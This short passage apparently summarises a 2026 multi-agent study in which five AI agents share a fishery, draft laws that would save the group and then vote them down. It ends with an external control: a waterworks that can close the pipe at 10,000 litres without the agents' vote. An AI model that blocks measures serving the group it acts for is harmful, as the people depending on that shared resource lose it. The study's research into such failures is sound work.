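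In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents share a fishery and write their own laws, which can include fines, transfers and expelling a member. The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, then voted them down. More reasoning before each decision helped somewhat, as did a treasury that already held resources. At the reservoir, the waterworks can close the pipe at 10,000 litres without the agents' vote.
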